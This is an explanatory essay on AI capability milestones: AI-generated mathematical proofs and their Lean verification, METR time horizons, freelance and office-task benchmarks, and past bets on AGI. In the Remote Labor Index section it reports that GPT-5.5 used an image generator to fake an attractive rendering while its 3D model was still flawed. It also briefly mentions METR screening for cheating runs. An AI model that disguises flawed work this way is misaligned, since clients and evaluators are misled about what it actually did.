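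A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, based on OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. The average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

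OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign and repaired 14 others. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave in late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

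Two more claims about Millennium problems followed, with different degrees of confirmation.

| Claim | Announced | What others have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | 8 September | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct | The written paper does not match the Lean proof |
| The 372 groups of results | 6 October | About 42% have Lean proofs | Most of the rest, and whether each Lean statement matches the original problem |
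| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accept the Lean proof | Whether it answers any part of the prize problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean specialists certified it within a day | Human understanding, and the prize |

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, received the most thorough checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean he had produced with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

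Outsiders are most likely to forget the third check, whether the theorem proved is the one the problem asks for, because a computer will also certify a proof of the wrong theorem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit argues that this is roughly what happened with Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The official problem accepts the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI supplied only if the solver also establishes certain further properties. Lean cannot settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what the problem asks.

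### How models got better

First, models began to write out their reasoning before answering. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) credits this method and carefully chosen training data for the high scores on MATH. At the end of 2024, it still described models' success without formal proofs as mostly limited to high-school mathematics, up to the level of the AIME contest.

Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason better. In one common form, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program scores each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the average and the model learns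 nothing. The problems therefore have to get harder as the model improves, and mathematics has an almost unlimited supply at every level.

This training can also reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number, and it doesn't work for problems that require a proof. Lean solves both problems because a program can check every step and reward only valid proofs. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, but models now do much of this too. In 2022, Marcus proposed turning ordinary proofs into checkable code as one of his tests of AI.

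### Is the skill narrow?

The systems that nearly won gold in 2024 could only do mathematics, but general language models have since overtaken them. Wei said that OpenAI's 2025 result didn't come from a narrow, task-specific method. Astra also writes software and plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it combines mathematical skill with breadth like GPT-3's. But its developers trained it on many kinds of tasks, so its breadth doesn't show that learning mathematics makes a model better at anything else.

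In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most had improved at mathematics without improving as much in other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Its gains carried over well to other tasks when it was trained with reinforcement learning, but it often lost general abilities when it learned to imitate written solutions. The training method thus seems to matter as much as the subject, although a result from one fairly small model may not hold for the largest ones.

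Models that are strong at mathematics can still make elementary mistakes, as strong mathematicians can. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K wrong. Some models also advise people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. Epoch AI compares such errors to human cognitive biases, since people get the word problem wrong too. It thinks the errors are becoming rarer and that a model would often notice them during a longer task. They are weak evidence that a model can't reason, but they show that success at hard tasks doesn't guarantee competence at easy ones.

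### Does research mathematics require general intelligence?

The bettor who wrote *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* thought that little of fundamental importance would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics. Applied to research, the reasoning behind this view might go as follows:

1. No fixed recipe leads to the proof of an open problem.
2. So finding one takes judgement about which ideas are promising, analogies with other problems, and new concepts.
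3. These abilities are not specific to mathematics, so a system that has them can use them elsewhere.
4. So a system that can do research mathematics has general intelligence.

The first statement is largely right. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide every mathematical statement. But that limit also applies to people, and a system can do useful research without solving every problem.

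The usual objection to the second is that mathematics can be checked, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that passes. It may therefore need much less judgement than a person with time for only a few. But checking alone is not enough. If a proof has 50 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^50 possible routes, far too many to try. If the system picks a right step 90% of the time, however, it will get all 50 right in 0.9^50 of its attempts, or about one in 200. With a checker to pick out the correct attempt from the many wrong ones, such a system will soon find a proof.

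So the system still needs judgement, but that judgement can be less reliable than most other work requires. A manager, by contrast, can't try 200 reorganisations of a company and keep the best. The same checks also make it possible to train that judgement over millions of attempts, which is much harder for skills that take months to show results.

The third statement is therefore the weakest. Judgement about proofs may carry over to programming, where tests also give quick feedback, but it does not necessarily extend to negotiating or raising a child. The old argument about chess generalized in the same way, although mathematics draws on a far wider range of ideas than chess, and the successful models are not specialized mathematics programs.

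Research also involves more than proving things. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that mathematics has always been about building structures and understanding them, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). AI has done much worse at this than at proving things. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that almost no human had understood any of the October proofs when they appeared, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in his field.

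People also supplied some of the direction. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar theorem in a simpler setting and found a substitute for the part that didn't carry over. Claude then worked out crucial details that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, sees no comparable starting point for the problem's second half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If AI solved that half without a human plan, it would be better evidence of originality than the proofs so far.

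### Which mathematical milestone to choose

A system could clearly reach any of these milestones without being AGI, since it could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lack long-term memory. But they all fail the criterion of no special training, because developers have used mathematics more than almost any other subject to train reasoning.

MATH is the weakest candidate. Its problems have been public since 2021, and the first system to pass 50% was a Google model specialized for mathematics. Tier 4's problems are harder and mostly secret, but anyone who bet on a score of 90% before June 2026 would have had to argue about which version counted.

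Olympiad gold has the best human baseline of the four. Hundreds of contestants attempt the same new problems under the same rules, and experienced judges grade them. In 2025, the official judges graded some AI solutions by the same criteria, which Epoch AI regards as a model for future benchmarks. But six problems a year are too few to show much about reliability, and the difficulty varies. A bet requiring a general language model rather than a specialised program would have avoided the 2015 problem that worried Christiano and paid out in July 2025.

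An open problem is the best protection against memorised answers, and a Lean proof settles whether the solution is valid. This test hardly measures reliability, since one success among thousands of failures is enough to pass. The forecaster would also have to choose the problem in advance, because a company that attempts 4,000 problems can choose which successes to publish. The bet should include the exact statement in Lean, or the two sides could disagree about what a valid proof proves.

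## Carrying out long tasks without help

A contest problem comes with everything the solver needs and ends with an answer, but most paid work takes many steps and often depends on other people to succeed. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a milestone based on this kind of work. He called it "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between the chatbots of the time and AGI. To reach it, an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online.

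### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes a version in which the AI has to invent a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the product for sale. To reach $1 million, it would presumably also have to set prices, advertise, reorder stock, answer complaints and notice when part of the plan was failing. GPT-3 could have drafted the plan, but it had no way to email a manufacturer, and a few pages of correspondence would have filled its context window.

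Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, but in January 2026, by then the head of Microsoft's AI division, he was still waiting for one to do so. Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman* quotes his new version of the test, in which he asks whether an agent can "legally" make the $1 million and calls this the next big milestone "on our way to AGI". The new version doesn't mention a shop, so an agent could also trade shares or place bets.

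An agent could therefore pass by luck. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $100,000 and plays until he has either $1 million or nothing will reach $1 million one time in ten. An agent with no business sense could do nearly as well with legal bets. If a developer started ten such agents, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Three successes in three attempts would be much better evidence, since a gambler would have only a one in a thousand chance of doing that.

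The original version depends less on luck, but market conditions still affect the result. Someone who happened to be selling face masks in early 2020 could make money much more easily than someone selling suitcases. The test is also self-polluting in Newman's sense. If one agent can find products that return ten times the investment, thousands of copies of it will look for the same products, and competition will reduce the profit.

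A judge would also need to know whether Suleyman's $1 million means sales or profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes it as profit, which would take $10 million in sales at a 10% margin. The judge would also have to decide how much human help to allow. An AI can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so a person has to do it, and a person who refuses to sign a bad contract has done some of the agent's work.

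Nobody has measured how often people pass this test, but most would surely fail, including many who are good at their jobs. We would therefore learn little from an agent's failure. Repeated success at honest selling would be impressive, but the agent could still be unable to do most other jobs.

In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, however, it lost money. Some models misread a delivery schedule, concluded that the business had failed and never recovered.

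In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with people to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The customers in Vending-Bench buy according to a formula and can't bargain, which may be why a model could do well there and badly in the office.

### How METR measures the length of a task

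A single business can succeed by luck, so a sounder test would use many tasks with known difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, do most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.
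2. The model attempts each task six times, using tools such as a code editor. Automatic tests score the attempts, and reviewers look for runs that cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as follows, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

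chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

The table shows the result for an invented model with a horizon of two hours and k = 1.

| Length of the task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap was wider for GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

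The gap exists partly because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. Suppose a two-hour task has 12 steps of ten minutes each, and a model gets each step right 94.4% of the time. It will finish the whole task about half the time, and a 40-minute task of four steps about 80% of the time. GPT-5's success rate dropped at shorter task lengths than this example predicts, probably because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group could get very reliable work from it, but those tasks can't be identified from the horizon.

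METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Joining short tasks together does not make a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

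### From seconds to a working week

The figures below come from different versions of METR's tasks, so only the large differences matter.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
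| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR estimated GPT-3's horizon in its first set of results, and the figure matches the extrapolation from GPT-4. When METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had tested (METR, 2026). It left out GPT-3, partly because the model would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

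In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with the rise since GPT-3, but it could decide a bet on whether a model had reached a ten-hour horizon.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview two months later, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks or exceeds the length of all of them. The benchmark was becoming saturated, even though a time horizon, unlike a percentage score, has no maximum.

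METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are partly estimates because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

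Even the measured times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37.

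A tenfold increase in time horizon can also be much harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster would have learned little more from a 30-minute milestone than from a 3-minute one.

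### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for money. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and took a median of 11.5 hours each, at a median price of $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

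The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the results from mid-2026.

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The evaluators had assessed only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Freelancers score 100% because their own work is the standard. A second freelancer would probably fail to match the first on some projects, so the gap between AI and people is smaller than the table suggests.

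GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, gave much higher scores. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in nearly half of cases, and OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December.

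The difference between seven and eleven hours is much too small to explain such different scores. In GDPval, the model mostly produces documents, spreadsheets and slides, and is given the background it needs. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, where an agent has to operate specialised software and judge how the result looks or sounds. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed.

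The score also depends on who judges the work. AI judges tried on the Remote Labor Index gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 a score about two and a half times too high. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover the faked picture, and current agents are bad at using the software this requires. The AI judges did rank the models in the right order, so they could show which model was better but not whether a model had reached a milestone.

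Agents also have trouble with errands that take a person much less time. In ShellBench, a test from November 2026, they deal with emails, calendars, receipts and bills, with some outdated information and phishing messages mixed in. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Astra had the best score, but in three identical runs of each task, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with a 79% chance of success on every run would have had about the same result. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3%.

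A model that can finish a week's worth of programming may be unable to manage a family's calendar reliably. ShellBench's results also depend on the harness. One of Meta's models scored 56% with one harness and 38.1% with another. The researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products, which might do better.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal figures allow a comparison within METR's own field. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from drawing METR's kind of curve through each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

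| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. But it was only a small fraction of the working week reported for Astra, and the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents had become much better at long assignments without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The exact values are unreliable because the growth rate is based on only two points and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data.

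The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, and Google's on tasks about nine minutes long. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear assignments and faulty tools. He finds that the task lengths METR's trend would predict from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times too long, and he thinks the gap is growing.

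METR anticipated part of this gap. Its paid experts start each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to ten. The type of work explains some of the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write software for running finished models.

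Researchers may also give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. A fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but METR's automatic tests can pass work that a colleague would send back. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work. Both measures are valid, but the internal figures from researchers' assignments come closer to what an employer would want to know.

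### Does a long task require general ability?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge for each one. To finish a long task, a system has to plan, keep track of what it has done and notice its mistakes. Those abilities are useful in nearly every occupation, and a model that acquires them through programming might be able to use them elsewhere, so the length of the tasks it can finish may be a sign of generality.

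METR estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single number can't describe how long a task a system can handle. Two orders of magnitude is the difference between a working day and about five minutes.

Programming is also a favourable field for AI because a computer can check the results, which suits reinforcement learning. METR's horizon therefore fails the criterion of no special training, as the mathematical milestones do.

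*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One person could do either task at a desk, without having to persuade a client or operate machinery. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

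A long task does not necessarily require long-term memory. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours, so it may never have to remember anything from one day to the next. A person doing the same work would remember Monday's mistakes on Friday. A model could therefore reach a horizon of a week and still score zero on long-term memory storage in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues.

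Critics and METR disagree less about this than some article titles suggest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the way people share the chart online, often to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks are "cleaner" than most work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. The remaining dispute is about forecasting. METR's chart is a useful early warning if ability in messy work follows the same curve a year or two later, but it could mislead people for a long time if high reliability improves much more slowly, as the OpenAI figures may indicate.

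### When the milestone would become AGI

A model that can complete half of the tasks that take a person one working day is clearly beyond GPT-3, which reached that success rate only on tasks of a few seconds, but it is also clearly short of AGI. Success on longer tasks would still fall short of AGI if all of them involved software. A system that could write an operating system in one attempt, which would take a person many years, might still be unable to design a ring or run an office shop.

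As tasks get longer, they eventually start to require a broader range of skills. Few year-long projects consist only of programming. Someone also has to find out what the users want, persuade colleagues and change the plan when the budget shrinks. People also learn about a project over a year of working on it, so a task of that length would test learning on the job, unless the necessary knowledge could be supplied at the start.

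A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, so a one-week horizon would have to double 5.6 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. If the 80% horizon stayed at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would reach a working year about seven months later. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because the calculation assumes that the trend continues and doesn't cover work outside METR's fields.

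The Forecasting Research Institute's standard, 90th-percentile performance in every non-physical occupation, shows how much more breadth AGI would need. Many tasks in those occupations take only minutes, and a system could meet the standard without working alone for a year. But succeeding half the time would not be enough, since an accountant who completes half of her assignments correctly would not be in the 90th percentile. For AGI, the success rate on ordinary tasks in every field matters more than the length of the longest task a system can sometimes finish.

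A milestone short of AGI therefore needs to be broader than METR's tasks and narrower than all office work. Completing half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index would be one such milestone. GPT-3 could not have opened most of the project files. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, so even a system that completed every project might be unable to handle a call from a dissatisfied customer.

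## Lists of milestones, the bets on them, and what passing one shows

Any single milestone has weaknesses, so people who bet on AI often combine several in a list. Many of these lists resemble answers to a question Eliezer Yudkowsky asked at a conference and described in 2017. A panel of well-known AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

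After a silence, two of them answered. One said no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best result at the time was between 50 and 60%. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that people interpret using everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to say what is too big. Both predictions held for two years, but a language model scored 90% on the schemas before the end of 2019.

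Yudkowsky found the silence more revealing than the answers, because he thought that anyone who could say what AI won't do in ten years should easily be able to say what it won't do in two. That is a little unfair, since someone can be sure that a large goal is years away without knowing which parts of it will be achieved first. But forecasters need to name something they expect AI to fail at if they are to learn from its successes.

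### Predictions about GPT-4

Users of the forum LessWrong asked the same kind of question about GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The first two predictions below come from the 2021 thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, and the others come from a 2022 thread.

| GPT-4 will not... | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| multiply five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy | – | Right |
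| answer more than half the questions in school science textbooks | – | Almost certainly wrong |
| contribute to the core thinking involved in AI programming | 95% | Wrong on a loose reading, since programmers soon used it for machine-learning code |
| know today's date | 90% | Right for the model alone, but ChatGPT puts the date in the prompt |
| recognise a letter or figure drawn with keyboard characters | 85% | Mostly right |
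| apply the instruction that "mouse" means "world" when asked whether a mouse or a rat is bigger | – | Wrong |
| play Twenty Questions honestly without external memory | – | Right, because it could not secretly settle on an object |
| run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer | over 99% | Right, since OpenAI never released the model |

Several of the correct predictions have little to do with intelligence. Failing to give the date, for example, doesn't show a lack of it, since a person who had been asleep for an unknown time couldn't give the date either. The prediction about multiplication was better because it concerned a definite skill. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. A participant had extrapolated from GPT-3's scores that five-digit multiplication would take about 400 trillion parameters, but later models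 did it by writing out the steps or using a calculator.

The science prediction was the least accurate. Its author expected GPT-4 to get about 1% of the harder questions right, those that ask a pupil to combine ideas. One sample question was whether you would weigh the same on the sun as on Earth. GPT-4 later got the top mark in Advanced Placement Biology, an American exam that includes written answers.

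A companion thread, *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, was for feats with about a 5% chance. One participant suggested a grandmaster rating on the programming site Codeforces. Four months later, he was 95% sure that no model would reach that rating in 2023 and thought it quite unlikely in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had a rating of 2,727, well above the 2,400 needed for grandmaster.

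Another participant expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem within five years. Someone with a background in mathematics replied that dominating humanity was probably easier for an AI. If the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 stands, the prediction came true about a year before its deadline.

### The bet of Barnett and Besiroglu

People who make predictions on forums rarely name a judge or define success. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu tried to fix this in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven events and a rule for judging each. They were responding to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. They bet that no more than one of the events would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at three to one in their favour.

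| Event | What the rule requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Over 80% in every one of the 57 subjects | Doubtful, though averages are well above 80% |
| A huge training run | Over 10^30 operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices, for one model that isn't for driving | The $1 billion is likely on some readings; no known run is near 10^30 |
| MATH | Over 90% without a calculator or running code | Met by early 2025 |
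| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt each that passes every test | Unclear, as developers now mostly report other tests |
| Olympiad gold | A credible announcement under Christiano's criteria, on problems outside the training data | Met in July 2025 |
| Dishes | A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher with an error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of the human time | Not shown |
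| Tesla's self-driving | Tesla reports fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, in all normal weather and on all normal roads | Not shown |

The MMLU rule is stricter than it looks because a model's best subjects can't make up for its worst. It may even be impossible to satisfy honestly. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they examined had errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so perfect knowledge of virology might not be enough to score 80%.

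The computing rule's two thresholds, 10^30 operations and $1 billion, are very far apart. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^30. The $1 billion threshold is also ambiguous. A forum participant thought that training one model on hardware worth that much would be enough, but Barnett answered that the money would have to be spent on a single model, so a company that used a $2 billion computer for ten models might not qualify.

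For Tesla, the rule counts mistakes that a human driver prevented, so crash figures for supervised cars aren't enough. Any gross violation of a traffic law is a major mistake, and few people could drive 100,000 miles, roughly eight years of ordinary American driving, without one.

Barnett and Besiroglu chose tasks that looked trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system only a few steps away from one. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots or AI that could solve mathematics word problems. The original poster replied that a system could become dangerous through software engineering alone, since driving and handling objects require different abilities. Events so far have favoured this objection, because AI passed the mathematical tests years ahead of the physical ones. Failure at a physical task such as dishwashing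 is therefore weak evidence about a system's ability to reason.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett's $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against Barnett's $500 for 2030. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the second bet, but at those odds it was worth taking if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

Few people accepted, but the others may still have been sincere. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that requires 75% confidence in a related event. Winning money is also less attractive to people who expect a catastrophe before the payout. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem when they bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world still exists in 2030.

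### Why Barnett conceded early

Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH less than three months after the offer. Barnett then lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He downloaded the dataset and found many problems so simple that Wolfram Alpha could solve them. At first, neither he nor Besiroglu thought the deadline bet was already lost, but Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December.

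In a retrospective, Barnett criticised nearly every item:

- MMLU scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25%.
- Spending on computation would pass the limit easily if the existing trend continued for another three and a half years.
- About 80% of the MATH problems needed little mathematical insight.
- Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct.
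- Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win Olympiad gold.
- Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla item demanded less than he had intended.

The only item he still defended was the dishwasher. He was probably too hard on himself about Tesla, since a car can drive a long way and still commit a gross violation. But by the original deadline, AI had passed both MATH and the Olympiad, which justified his concession. A strict judge might have rejected the MATH result, because the rules excluded models that had seen the test problems in training. The bet would then have depended on what "$1 billion" meant.

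### Dishes and coffee in a strange kitchen

The dishwasher rule requires more than an impressive video. A demonstration has to cover at least ten dishes, give the failure rate, and begin from a natural arrangement that nobody has programmed the robot to handle. A mistake counts if it could easily break a dish, even if none breaks. In a dispute, the bettors would ask the first author on the robot's paper or video whether it met the conditions.

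In April 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controlled robots in houses that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms. The model did better as the company added more homes to the training data, up to about a hundred. The robots still made mistakes, and putting a plate in a sink is much easier than loading a dishwasher and then stacking everything in a cupboard.

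In October 2025, the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO, a home robot from the company 1X. It took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher while a person controlled it remotely. A humanoid from another company, Figure, did much better in January 2026. It emptied and refilled a dishwasher in about four minutes without human control, but Figure chose the kitchen and didn't publish the failure rate that the bet requires.

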